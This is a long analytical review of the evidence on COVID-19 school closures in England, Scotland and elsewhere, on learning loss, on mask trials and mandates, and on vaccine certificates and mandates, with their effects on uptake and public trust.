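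The committee's best estimate was that closing schools would reduce the reproduction number, R, by 10 to 20 per cent. Schools would have to stay closed for several months to maintain the effect. This modest reduction could matter because the committee expected R to be close to one under the measures announced on 16 March. Closures would make the epidemic shrink if R was 1.1, by bringing it down to between 0.88 and 0.99, but not if R was 1.3, which would fall only to between 1.04 and 1.17. The committee could not say how likely closures were to bring R below one, but it thought the NHS would probably run out of critical-care beds without them. The next day SAGE advised closing schools nationally, and the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced that schools in England would close to most pupils after 20 March.

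Scottish ministers' advisers gave them even less encouragement to close schools. A paper for their cabinet on 17 March advised that closures would not slow transmission "to a great extent" and might put grandparents at more risk, according to EdCentral's *Cabinet advised closing schools was unlikely to greatly slow Covid, inquiry told*. Two days later John Swinney, the education secretary, announced that schools would close. According to The Independent, he testified that ministers had considered no alternative at that point because the situation was so grave.

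The uncertainty of that week explains the decision better than it explains the lack of preparation. Susan Acland-Hood, the senior civil servant at the Department for Education, accepted at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that SAGE had raised the possibility of mass closures from 4 February and that no operational planning had followed. The BBC's *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears* reports that planning began only the day before the decision. Williamson, who described a "discombobulating 24-hour sea change", admitted failures but rejected the charge of an "extraordinary dereliction of duty" when counsel put it to him at another hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Officials could have used the six weeks from 4 February to work out how to teach children at home, whether or not schools eventually closed.

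### What happened where schools stayed open

Some early evidence was alarming. *SARS-CoV-2 infection in schools in a northern French city* describes an outbreak that began unnoticed in January 2020. Antibody tests showed that 38 per cent of participating pupils and 43 per cent of teachers at one high school had caught the virus, compared with 10 to 12 per cent of the pupils' parents and relatives. Teenagers could clearly spread the virus at school when nobody took precautions. The pattern in nearby primary schools was less clear.

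Sweden offered a better test of what closures would achieve. It kept schools open for children aged 6 to 15, with compulsory attendance, and moved upper secondary teaching online. Jonas Vlachos, Edvin Hertegård and Helena Svaleryd used national registers to compare the parents and teachers of pupils who stayed in school with those of pupils taught online. Both groups faced the same epidemic and the same general restrictions. Vlachos said in a Stockholm University statement that other studies had struggled to separate the effects of school closures from those of other measures governments took at the same time.

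In Sweden, parents whose children attended open schools had 17 per cent higher odds of infection. Teachers in open schools had twice the odds of colleagues teaching online, and their partners' odds were about 30 per cent higher. Johns Hopkins' *The effects of school closures on SARS-CoV-2 among parents and teachers* estimates about one extra infection per 1,000 parents and five per 1,000 teachers. Testing was limited that spring, so the true numbers were higher. The comparison also misses infections that spread from these families to the rest of the population. But the schools took few precautions. They did not reduce class sizes and rarely used masks (University of Washington, 2021). Since the extra risk fell mainly on teachers, protecting them was an alternative to sending pupils home.

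Reopening schools looked safe where infection was rare. Godøy, Grøtting and Hart (2022), in *Reopening schools in a context of low COVID-19 contagion*, compared Norwegian families and teachers with groups who had little exposure to classrooms. They found no increase in infections among pupils, parents or teachers as a whole after a six-week closure ended, and only a small, temporary increase among upper secondary teachers. *Shut and re-open* reached a similar conclusion about Denmark and Norway, but found that reopening could speed up the epidemic in Germany, where more people were infected.

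The Japanese study by Fukumoto and his co-authors appears to go further. Some, but not all, Japanese municipalities closed their schools in spring 2020, while prefectures set other restrictions. On 6 April, for example, schools were closed in 256 of the municipalities in the data and open in 483. The researchers matched each municipality whose schools were open with the most similar one whose schools were closed, using past cases, location and 39 social, economic and political variables, and followed both for three weeks. The municipalities with closed schools did not have significantly fewer cases.

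This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Endo (2024), in *‘Not finding causal effect’ is not ‘finding no causal effect’*, reanalysed the data and found that the margin of error was wide enough to include a complete elimination of cases. Japan had few infections that spring, and the matching reused some municipalities with closed schools many times, so the comparison contained only about as much information as 40 to 50 independent municipalities. When Endo altered the data to simulate closures that cut infections by 50 or even 80 per cent, the same method mostly failed to detect an effect. In almost half the matched pairs for 6 April, the two municipalities were in different prefectures, where other restrictions could differ.

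Small samples also limit the evidence that closures work. *School closures help reduce the spread of COVID-19* (Mueed, Aliani and colleagues, 2022) compared Islamabad, which closed all its schools in November 2020, with Peshawar, which closed only some. Ten days later, daily cases had fallen by 89 more in Islamabad than in Peshawar, but the uncertainty interval ran from 196 fewer cases to 18 more. With only two cities, any other difference between them could explain the result. The Swedish study is the most informative, and it suggests a small benefit from closing schools for younger teenagers during the first wave.

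### Keeping schools closed

A first school closure gives governments time to gather information. Pupils lose a few weeks of lessons, whereas wrongly keeping schools open might fill hospitals before anyone could correct the mistake. This argument weakens with every extension, because pupils miss more lessons and the information governments were waiting for arrives. Each renewal therefore needs its own justification, with new estimates of its benefits and harms.

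Governments diverged most at this stage.

| Place | Spring 2020 | Autumn 2020 | First half of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open for ages 6–15; upper secondary online | Open; upper secondary online again from December | Mostly open for ages 6–15; older pupils partly online |
| France | Closed from mid-March; phased return from 11 May | Open, with part-time attendance in some upper secondary schools | Open except for three to four weeks in April, including holidays |
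| England | Closed to most pupils from 20 March; some year groups back from 1 June | Open | Closed to most pupils from January to 8 March |
| Florida | Closed from March until summer | Open, under a state order to offer classroom teaching | Open |
| California | Closed from March until summer | Remote in most large districts | Many districts remote until spring; Los Angeles began reopening in April |

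England's medical advisers supported reopening schools. On 23 August 2020 the UK's chief medical officers and their deputies issued a consensus statement on its risks and benefits, intended to encourage attendance. Chris Whitty later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had been "consistently keen to minimise education disruption". Schools stayed open through the November lockdown.

Schools closed in January 2021 for a new reason, the more transmissible Alpha variant. On 22 December SAGE advised that restrictions like November's, with schools open, were highly unlikely to keep R below one. Evidence from Sweden's first wave could not rule that out. Ministers had good reason to reconsider keeping schools open, though they let many primary schools open for one day before closing them.

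Many American school districts taught remotely for most of a year. The political scientists Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger found that local partisanship and the strength of teachers' unions predicted districts' plans for autumn 2020 better than local infection rates did. Expert advice was divided. In June 2020 the American Academy of Pediatrics urged schools to aim for in-person attendance. In February 2021, however, the CDC still recommended reduced attendance or remote teaching, with exceptions, where transmission was high, which then meant most of the country. Critics of expert-led mandates can blame the CDC for part of the delay in reopening, but local politics drove many of these decisions.

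### What pupils lost

Remote teaching began with little preparation. *The impact of Covid-19 on student achievement* reports that many teachers lacked the skills for it, some pupils had no computer or quiet room, and parents had to supervise lessons while working.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning* (Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell, 2023) pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils were on average 0.14 standard deviations behind where they would normally have been (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.17). If scores are normally distributed, a deficit of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 44th.

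To convert this deficit into time, the researchers assumed that pupils normally gain about 0.4 standard deviations in a school year. Dividing 0.14 by 0.4 gives 0.35 of a school year, which is the basis for the University of Oxford headline *More than one third of year's learning lost in pandemic*. In a ten-month school year, that is 3.5 months, with a range of about 2.5 to 4.25. The conversion is rough because young children progress faster than teenagers. For a group that normally gains 0.2 standard deviations a year, the same deficit would equal seven months.

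Poorer children lost more learning, and losses were larger in mathematics than in reading. Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and colleagues studied 2.1 million American pupils and linked poorer children's larger losses to remote teaching. High-poverty schools that taught remotely for most of 2020–21 lost about half a year of progress in mathematics. Where schools had taught in person, the gap in mathematics between high- and low-poverty schools did not widen.

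Recovery has been slow. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main American national test, average mathematics scores fell by five points in fourth grade and eight in eighth grade between 2019 and 2022. Reading scores fell by three points in both grades. By 2024 fourth-graders had regained two points in mathematics and eighth-graders had regained none, while reading scores had fallen by another two points in both grades. The Education Recovery Scorecard, a project of researchers at Harvard and Stanford, estimated in February 2025 that the average pupil was still almost half a grade level behind the 2019 average, and that the richest districts were nearly four times as likely as the poorest to have recovered. In England, the share of 11-year-olds reaching the expected standard in mathematics fell from 79 per cent in 2019 to 71 per cent in 2022, and had risen only to 74 per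 cent by 2025.

Closures cannot account for all of this. American reading scores were already falling before 2020 and kept falling after schools reopened. Eighth-grade mathematics scores fell by six points in California and eight in Florida between 2019 and 2022, although Florida had reopened its schools much earlier. In the PISA tests, Swedish 15-year-olds lost about 21 points in mathematics between 2018 and 2022, while English pupils lost about 12, though too few English schools and pupils took part for a firm comparison. A study of 97,000 younger Swedish pupils found no loss in reading. These broad comparisons mix the effects of closures with those of illness, absence and older trends, so they cannot refute Goldhaber and Kane's more detailed evidence, but they are evidence against attributing the whole three and a half months to closures.

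Many children would also have missed lessons if schools had stayed open. The Trades Union Congress (2025), which represents British unions, told the Inquiry that many pupils with a right to attend during the closures stayed away for fear of infection. English schools were still meant to take vulnerable children, but in April 2020 fewer than one in ten of these children attended.

Staff had reason to worry. *Schooling amidst a pandemic in the United States* points out that many teachers were older or already ill. *Was the risk of death among the population of teachers* cites studies in which teachers in Scotland were 40 per cent more likely than the general population to have a diagnosed infection when schools were open, and teachers in Finland were 50 to 70 per cent more likely. Some schools would have had to send classes home for lack of staff, so the realistic alternative to closure in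 March 2020 was a partly empty school. That alternative looks much better for a child without a laptop than for one whose parents could teach at home.

Protecting older relatives is a less straightforward argument for closure. Children could bring the virus home from school, but closures could leave grandparents looking after them. SPI-M-O considered this and judged it highly likely that the benefit of closure to the whole population would outweigh the harm.

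### Who had to count the cost

In its statement, SPI-M-O considered grandparents because they might need intensive care. It also considered letting pupils sit exams in otherwise closed schools, and concluded that this would barely affect transmission. The statement contained no estimate of what pupils would lose by missing months of lessons. The modellers answered the question they had been given, which was whether closures would keep the NHS within its capacity.

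Elected politicians were responsible for weighing that answer against the harm to education, as a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in defence of SAGE argued. The Department for Education told the Inquiry that it was not responsible for modelling the virus or for the core decisions, and had relied on SAGE and others. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, heard about the department's concerns before the first closure, but nobody asked for its advice, according to evidence at a further hearing of the Inquiry (2025). No body with SAGE's standing had a duty to report lost schooling to the Prime Minister. The Inquiry found that the Cabinet, where an education secretary might have raised the issue, was often sidelined.

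The two kinds of harm also became visible at different speeds. Ministers received figures for intensive care every day. Learning losses take months to appear in test results, and England cancelled its national primary school tests in both 2020 and 2021. A minister could act honestly on all the numbers available and still give too little weight to the harm that had none. By November 2020 this imbalance had narrowed, when the Department for Education gave SAGE a paper on the benefits of remaining in education. Ministers who closed schools again in January had less excuse for overlooking the cost. Williamson told the Inquiry that Johnson "chose the NHS over children", according to The Week's *Was shutting schools during Covid a mistake?*

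Hallett's 2025 report on political decision-making heavily criticised how the decision to close schools was made. Children's Rights Alliance for England's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* summarises her findings. She contrasted the careful discussion of a London lockdown with the hasty decision on schools, made with limited evidence that closing them would help. No government in the UK was ready to educate most children at home, and none assessed the impact in detail before closing schools. Closures also separated children from teachers who might have noticed abuse, a danger she considered foreseeable. The report notes a 31 per cent rise in deaths and serious harm among babies under one in England from April to September 2020, compared with a year earlier. Babies do not attend school, so that figure is better evidence of the effects of lockdown and the loss of other services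 than of school closures.

Her report also suggests that scientists cared about more than infection. When England limited gatherings to six people in autumn 2020, SAGE and some ministers pressed to exempt young children. Wales and Scotland exempted children, but the government in London refused because it wanted simple rules.

Hallett recommended a legal requirement in England to assess how decisions affect children's rights. She accepted that there might be no time for this in the first days of a crisis, but said officials should do it as soon as circumstances allow, since even a late assessment can lead to exceptions or extra help. Her report on children is still to come. The Inquiry commissioned an expert report on education for its autumn 2025 hearings on children (McCluskey, Lewin and colleagues, 2025, in *Lessons in Learning*).

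A legal duty alone may achieve little. British public bodies already had to consider equality in their decisions, and the government produced an equality analysis before the Coronavirus Act, but the analysis did not cover the effects of closing schools in any detail. Johnson told the Inquiry that he had seen no such assessments when he made the main decisions.

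## Mask and vaccine mandates: what compulsion added

Unlike with school closures, researchers can estimate the effect of masks and vaccines separately from the effect of mandating them, because people could wear a mask or get vaccinated without a law, and many did. A mandate for an excellent vaccine adds little where almost everyone has already had it, and a mask law would achieve little, even if everyone obeyed it, if masks did not stop the virus.

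### How the advice on masks changed

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, urged Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying that masks did not protect the general public and that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on infectious disease, said on television that people had no reason to walk around in a mask. Several other countries also discouraged masks. *Face mask use during the COVID-19 pandemic* lists their reasons: there was little evidence that masks worked, hospitals needed the limited supply, and people who felt protected might neglect other precautions (risk compensation).

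Adams's message combined a shortage of masks, which is a reason to leave them to nurses even if they work well, with weak evidence that they work at all. Many people heard a contradiction, although the claims are compatible because a nurse spends hours close to infectious patients and is trained to fit a mask. In June Fauci said that officials had been worried about shortages for health workers. Sceptics then saw the earlier statements about effectiveness as a pretext.

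The advice changed as evidence grew that infected people could spread the virus before they had symptoms, or without ever developing any. Telling only sick people to wear masks no longer made sense. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings, which left medical masks for hospitals. The World Health Organization (WHO) waited until 5 June because, according to *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022), there were no randomised trials in the community and masks might create a false sense of security.

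No trial of masks against COVID-19 had reported results by June either, so the WHO changed its advice without the evidence it had said was missing. It relied on observational studies and laboratory tests, which was reasonable for a cheap precaution. Officials had made the worse mistake earlier, when they said masks were ineffective though they had not been tested.

### What the mask trials measured

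Abaluck and his co-authors later ran the largest trial. They enrolled 342,183 adults in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh and assigned half the villages at random to eight weeks of mask promotion. Households there received free masks and information, local leaders wore masks in public, and promoters at markets and mosques stopped people without masks to remind them to wear one. Observers found that 42.3 per cent of people wore a mask properly in the promotion villages, compared with 13.3 per cent in the others.

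The main outcome was the share of people who reported COVID-like symptoms and then tested positive for antibodies. It was 0.76 per cent in the control villages and 0.68 per cent in the promotion villages. The table gives the relative changes after adjustment, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Villages | Symptoms confirmed by antibodies | COVID-like symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| All promotion villages | −9.5% (−18.5 to −0.5) | −11.6% (−16.6 to −6.6) |
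| Surgical masks | −11.1% (−22.0 to −0.3) | −12.6% (−19.1 to −6.1) |
| Cloth masks | −5.8% (−21.9 to +10.3) | −9.3% (−17.7 to −0.9) |

Surgical masks reduced confirmed illness by 35 per cent among people aged 60 and over, with no clear reduction among those under 50. The trial also tested the WHO's worry that masks would give people a false sense of security. People in villages where masks were promoted kept their distance from others slightly more often (29 per cent of those observed, against 24 per cent in the comparison villages).

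The 9.5 per cent figure understates what masks could do, because promotion persuaded only 29 more people in every 100 to wear one. If the benefit rose in proportion to mask-wearing, moving from no masks to universal masks would cut illness by about a third (9.5 ÷ 0.288 ≈ 33). Nobody knows whether it does. The 9.5 per cent figure is also shaky, because only 40 per cent of people with symptoms agreed to a blood test, and staff and villagers knew which villages had the masks.

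*Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* shows a more serious problem: the promotion villages had significantly more participants than the control villages. The trial's figures imply that about 174,000 people had symptom data in the promotion villages and 161,000 in the control villages. The number of people who reported symptoms differed by only 4 per cent (13,307 in the promotion villages and 13,853 in the control villages). The rest of the 11 per cent gap in rates comes from the larger number of participants in the promotion villages. If staff who knew where the masks were going signed up more healthy people there, part of the measured benefit is an artefact. The trial is modest evidence for surgical masks and does not settle whether cloth masks work.

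An earlier Danish trial tested only whether masks protect the wearer. In the spring of 2020, when few Danes wore masks, Henning Bundgaard and colleagues gave surgical masks to half of about 6,000 participants. Over a month, 1.8 per cent of that half caught the virus and 2.1 per cent of the rest did, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial could not show whether masks stop infected people from spreading the virus, which was the main reason for asking everyone to wear one.

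In January 2023 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, combined these trials with older ones in *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues, 2023). Its lead author, Tom Jefferson, later joined Heneghan in attacking the Covid Inquiry's modelling. The review pooled nine community trials and found 5 per cent less influenza-like or COVID-like illness in the groups given masks, with a confidence interval from 16 per cent less to 9 per cent more. In the six trials that confirmed infections in a laboratory, the difference was close to zero, but the interval ran from 28 per cent fewer infections to 42 per cent more. Many of the trials studied influenza in ordinary seasons, and in many of them people given masks often did not wear them.

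Jefferson told an interviewer that there was no evidence that masks made any difference, and newspaper columnists repeated it. In March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, replied in its *Statement* on the review (2023). She called the claim that masks don't work "an inaccurate and misleading interpretation". She wrote that the review had examined whether *promoting* masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive.

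She was right about what the trials could measure, but the columnists' reading had some basis in the review. Its abstract states that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference", though it also contains a warning against firm conclusions a few paragraphs later. Soares-Weiser apologised for the wording of the plain-language summary and asked for changes to both the summary and the abstract, but Cochrane dropped the request in June 2024 after discussions with the reviewers.

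Neither the Bangladesh trial nor the review estimates the effect of a legal mandate. The trials compared people who received masks or encouragement with people who did not, and the second group faced no fines. Bangladesh had required masks by law since late May 2020, including in all 600 villages in the trial, with little or no enforcement. Observers at 1,441 sites around the country saw 51 per cent of people wearing masks a few days before the rule or just as it took effect, and 26 per cent four weeks later. The Bangladesh trial therefore measured the effect of adding active persuasion to a law that most villagers ignored.

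### What mask laws added

Researchers need data on mask wearing before and after a mask mandate to estimate its effect. Leech, Rogers-Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Mask wearing in community settings reduces SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, tracked mask wearing in 92 regions between May and September 2020, using a survey with nearly 20 million responses. They estimated that a region where everyone reported wearing a mask most of the time in public would have a reproduction number 25 per cent lower than one where nobody did (95 per cent interval 6 to 43 per cent). When they replaced mask wearing with the dates of mask mandates in their analysis, the effect disappeared.

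Mask mandates changed behaviour less than policymakers hoped. Reported mask wearing rose by an average of only 8.6 percentage points after a national mandate, and most of the increase came before the law took effect. In South Korea, 94 per cent of people were already wearing masks. In the Netherlands and Switzerland, which required masks only on public transport, few people wore them most of the time even three weeks later.

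Multiplying the two estimates gives the rough effect of the average mandate. If universal masking cuts R by 25 per cent, an extra 8.6 people in every 100 wearing masks would cut it by about 2 per cent. This reduction compounds with each round of infection, so after ten rounds, or about two months, there would be roughly a fifth fewer new cases (0.98 to the power of ten is 0.82). The calculation generously assumes that people reported their mask-wearing accurately. In rural Kenya, 88 per cent of people told telephone interviewers that they wore masks in public, but observers found that only 10 per cent did.

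American data suggest an even smaller contribution. *Heterogeneous impact of mask mandates on U.S. masking behavior* (Rader, Astley and colleagues, 2025) covers 555 counties in the two weeks before and after each one's mandate. The share of people who said they were very likely to wear a mask while buying groceries rose from 74 to 84 per cent. That share was already rising before the mandates, and only 3.4 points of the increase went beyond the existing trend. In the homes of friends and relatives, where much infection took place, the increase beyond the trend was 1.1 points, and the true effect could have been zero.

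Both studies may miss part of the effect, because people can start wearing masks when they hear that a law is coming, and a county's rule can influence its neighbours. Some places also responded much more strongly. Leech and his co-authors point to Ireland and to Germany, where mask wearing rose by around 40 per cent after local mandates in April 2020. *Face Masks During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites German research in which people complied better with a compulsory rule than with a voluntary one, and considered the compulsory rule fair. Under a voluntary rule, people can see little reason to wear a mask when others do not.

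Studies that compare infections directly, without measuring behaviour, are more favourable to mandates. In *Effectiveness of face masks for reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, a rapid review of research up to January 2023, 16 of 18 studies of mask mandates found that they reduced infection. But 91 per cent of the observational studies in the review had a critical risk of bias, often because governments had introduced other measures at the same time. The agreement among the mandate studies does not correct for this bias, because most of them share it.

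Rader and colleagues found larger increases in mask wearing in counties where few people had worn masks beforehand. This supports using mandates where advice has failed. But American officials often introduced them where the public already supported masks, and where a law could increase mask wearing the least.

### The argument from harm to others

Masks are a small imposition, but vaccination is a medical procedure and so a larger one. Most liberal accounts of public health let adults refuse treatment that would benefit only themselves, so the usual case for a vaccine mandate rests on protecting other people. An unvaccinated person is more likely to catch the virus and pass it on, the vaccine carries little risk, and the state may restrict a choice that endangers others. By this reasoning, a restaurant may turn away an unvaccinated customer to protect other diners.

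The strength of the argument depends on how well the vaccines prevent infection and transmission. In early 2021 they seemed to prevent both very well. But most certificates and workplace mandates came in the second half of that year, when protection against infection was already weakening.

Nick Andrews and colleagues at the UK Health Security Agency found that twenty weeks or more after a second Pfizer dose, protection against symptomatic illness from the Delta variant had fallen to 66 per cent, while protection against hospital admission was still 92 per cent. At 66 per cent, an unvaccinated person was about three times as likely to fall ill as a vaccinated one (1 ÷ 0.34). The Omicron variant spread around the world in December 2021. Twenty-five weeks after two Pfizer doses, protection against symptomatic illness from Omicron was only 9 per cent, so an unvaccinated person was just 1.1 times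 as likely to fall ill as a vaccinated one. A booster raised protection to 67 per cent, but protection fell to 46 per cent after ten weeks.

Vaccination might make people who still catch the virus less infectious. Bardosh, de Figueiredo and colleagues wrote in *The unintended consequences of COVID-19 vaccine policy* (2022) that vaccinated and unvaccinated people, once infected, pass the virus on at similar rates. This is roughly true of people vaccinated some months earlier, but too strong for the recently vaccinated. David Eyre and colleagues at Oxford found that people with Delta who had received two Pfizer doses infected about half as many of their contacts as unvaccinated people did, though the difference shrank within three months.

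Rules did not keep up with these findings. From February 2022 the European Union's travel certificate treated two doses as valid for 270 days, although most of their protection against catching Omicron was gone long before that. A diner with a valid certificate could by then be almost as likely to bring the virus into a restaurant as one without. Many American employers and universities gave no credit for a past infection, which also protected against severe illness.

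Defenders of mandates then argued that vaccination preserved hospital capacity. Protection against severe illness lasted, so each vaccination still reduced the chance that a COVID-19 patient would take a bed someone else needed. This argument also rests on harm to others, but it applies mainly to older people, whereas certificates had most influence on the young. Bardosh and his co-authors add that health systems do not penalise patients for smoking or obesity, which also fill beds. But illness from smoking does not surge as COVID-19 does, so the comparison is weaker when a wave threatens to overwhelm hospitals.

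The case for a vaccine mandate was strongest for staff who look after frail patients, but England's experience shows how quickly even that case could expire. The government required care home workers to be vaccinated from 11 November 2021. It planned to extend the rule to the NHS, but in January 2022 the Health Secretary, Sajid Javid, announced that he would drop both mandates because Omicron was less severe and the requirement was no longer proportionate. The care home rule ended in March. By then many people had lost their jobs because of it. The economists Sourafel Girma and David Paton estimated that the rule had reduced staffing in homes for the elderly by 3 to 4 per cent.

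### Whether requirements raised vaccination

Most European countries and Canada used certificates, also called vaccine passports. To enter a restaurant, gym or concert, people had to show that they had been vaccinated or, in some places, that they had recovered from Covid or tested negative. Governments hoped to make these venues safer and to persuade more people to get vaccinated. The evidence is much better on persuasion than on safety.

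Canada's ten provinces announced certificates on different dates between 5 August and 21 September 2021. Alexander Karaivanov and his colleagues at Simon Fraser University used these differences to compare provinces that had made the announcement with those that had not yet, adjusting for cases and deaths. Weekly first doses rose by about 66 per cent on average. Because more than 80 per cent of eligible Canadians had already had a first dose, the increase added only 2.9 percentage points to coverage by the end of October, or about 979,000 people.

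France, Italy and Germany introduced certificates nationally, leaving no regions without them to compare, so Karaivanov and his colleagues compared vaccinations there with a continuation of the earlier trend. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer compared six countries with a weighted mix of 19 that had no certificates, according to a summary by Oxford's Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science. A third study, *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake, health outcomes, and the economy*, modelled how uptake would have continued to the end of 2021 without certificates.

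| Country | Karaivanov and colleagues: added first-dose coverage by 31 October 2021 | *The effect of COVID certificates*: added first-dose coverage by end of 2021 | Mills and Rüttenauer: extra doses per 100 people over about two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 8 points | 13.0 points | 12.8 |
| Italy | 12 points | 9.7 points | 6.6 |
| Germany | 4.7 points | 6.2 points | No significant effect |

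The studies agree that certificates raised vaccination substantially in France and Italy. The precise figures are less certain, because the study that followed Italy for longer gives a lower estimate. The studies disagree about Germany. Mills and Rüttenauer found no effect in the 40 days after certificates began, when German coverage was already around average. In *The effect of COVID certificates*, the German gain becomes statistically significant only from late November, when the government extended the requirement to workplaces, where it was harder to ignore than in restaurants.

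Mills and Rüttenauer found the largest increases in vaccination among people under 30. When Switzerland required certificates only for nightclubs and large events, vaccination rose only among people under 20. It rose among people aged 20 to 49 once the rule covered restaurants and leisure venues. These were mostly people who saw little danger to themselves and had not got round to being vaccinated, and vaccinating them did the least to keep hospitals from filling. Compared with the control countries, cases fell after certificates were introduced in France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland, but rose in Israel and Denmark.

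American studies are less encouraging. Stephen Rains and Adam Richards compared vaccination in the two months before and after 19 states imposed mandates on groups such as state employees, and found no significant change. According to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*, their analysis could not have detected a small effect. Nine cities, including New York, required proof of vaccination in indoor venues. Pharmacy Times reports that a study of those rules found no consistent increase in first doses and no consistent reduction in cases or deaths.

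The results differ partly because the state mandates covered only certain workers, while Rains and Richards looked at the vaccination rate of the whole population. If a mandate covered 5 per cent of residents and raised vaccination among them by ten points, the state's rate would rise by only half a point. Timing also matters, because Canadians and Europeans responded to the announcement, often weeks before the rule took effect. A study that starts counting when a mandate takes effect treats much of that response as if it came before the policy, which makes the mandate look weaker.

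People could also avoid some rules more easily than others. The Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes* points out that a New Yorker could eat in the next town, while a French diner would have had to leave the country. The city rules still had drawbacks. More than 90 per cent of New York restaurants reported problems with customers, and the city dismissed 1,430 of its own workers for refusing the vaccine. Elijah Neilson, a co-author of the nine-city study, adds that by the time most cities acted, many of the people still unvaccinated were deeply resistant.

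Mandates for health workers were harder to avoid. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* reports that state mandates coincided with a rise of 3 to 6 percentage points in the share of health workers vaccinated, from 84 to 88 per cent beforehand, with nearly all of the rise in the first four weeks. That would be between a fifth and a half of those still unvaccinated. Because the study surveyed different workers each time, some of the rise could come from unvaccinated staff leaving the profession, as some English care workers did, rather than getting vaccinated.

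Austria went furthest, with its parliament making vaccination compulsory for almost all adults in February 2022. The law set fines of up to €3,600, but the government suspended it in March before anyone had to pay. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe*, a study of eight countries, found that certificates were associated with more vaccinations in all of them, while daily doses kept falling under Austria's general mandate. Most Austrians willing to be vaccinated already had been, and Omicron had removed much of the reason for a mandate. *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue* attributes the withdrawal to growing polarisation over the law.

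### The warning about backlash

Even a mandate that raises vaccination at first could lower it later. Bardosh and his co-authors made this argument most fully in May 2022. They agreed that the vaccines had greatly reduced severe illness and death, and that mandates and passports probably raised vaccination somewhat. But they considered the policies "scientifically questionable" and likely to do more harm than good.

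Bardosh and his co-authors devote much of their argument to *reactance*, the urge to resist when someone threatens one's freedom. A person with doubts about a vaccine may grow more suspicious when an employer threatens to dismiss them over it, and may then see every change in official guidance as proof that the doubts were justified. Officials made many such changes. They first presented vaccination as protection for the vulnerable, then as a route to herd immunity, and then as relief for hospitals. Politicians also blamed the unvaccinated for continuing restrictions, which Bardosh and his co-authors thought would harden opposition. They expected the damage to extend to routine vaccination and to trust in government and science.

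They presented these claims as hypotheses in the abstract, but their summary states that the evidence "strongly suggests" the damage had already happened. The evidence they had in 2022 was weaker than that, because much of it came from surveys and experiments in which people responded to imagined mandates. *The potential impact of vaccine passports on inclination to accept COVID-19 vaccinations*, a British survey, found that the prospect of passports made undecided people less inclined to accept a vaccine, but cautioned that it could not tell whether anyone would actually refuse as a result. Vaccination went up in France and Italy, which did introduce passports.

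*Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a 2023 review, puts more weight on what people did and concludes that passports could be effective despite the risk of reactance. One of its examples is Lithuania, which barred people without proof of vaccination from restaurants and larger shops, while neighbouring Poland required certificates only for international travel. The review rebuts the claim that coercion would fail immediately, but not the claim about later vaccines, because a person can reluctantly get vaccinated for a certificate in 2021 and refuse a flu jab in 2022.

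Rains and Richards seemed to have found this. They compared the 19 states with mandates to 22 that had banned vaccine requirements. Over the following winter, the mandate states had lower uptake of COVID-19 boosters and of flu vaccines for both adults and children. Critics of mandates could cite the lower uptake as evidence that mandates reduced voluntary vaccination.

The result depended on Rains and Richards's adjustment for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate, which in effect compared mandate states with ban states that had the same rate. But a mandate can itself raise that rate. If one state reached 70 per cent with a mandate and another reached 70 per cent without one, the first probably had more reluctant residents, who would also be less likely to want a booster or a flu vaccine. The adjustment therefore makes the mandate appear to have caused reluctance that existed before it.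 When Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, removed the adjustment, all three differences reversed, and the mandate states had significantly higher uptake of boosters and flu vaccines.

Fitzgerald does not claim that mandates caused the higher uptake. States that imposed them tend to be Democratic and to have residents who favor vaccines anyway. His reanalysis leaves the backlash hypothesis untested in these data. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (2026) found some indirect support for it, in that governors' executive orders against proof-of-vaccine rules increased vaccination. Some people may be more willing to accept a vaccine when a politician they trust has promised that nobody will force them.

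Routine childhood vaccination declined after the pandemic. The share of American kindergarten children with an exemption from a required vaccine rose from 2.5 per cent in 2019–20 to 3.6 per cent in 2024–25. Bardosh and his co-authors predicted this decline, but others expected it too. Missed appointments, online misinformation and the partisan argument over the COVID-19 vaccine would all have tended to reduce childhood vaccination even if no government had required adults to be vaccinated.

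### Trust in scientists, doctors and health agencies

Surveys clearly show that Americans' trust fell from its spring 2020 level. The table combines results from the Pew Research Center, Gallup, the health policy organisation KFF and the COVID States Project, in which Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed more than 440,000 adults.

| Question | Early level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that scientists act in the public's interest (Pew) | 87% in April 2020 | 73% in October 2023; 77% in October 2025 |
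| "A lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals (Perlis and colleagues) | 72% in April 2020 | 40% in January 2024 |
| Confidence in the medical system (Gallup) | 51% in 2020 | 34% in 2023 |
| Trust in the CDC for information on vaccines (KFF) | 63% in September 2023 | 47% in January 2026 |

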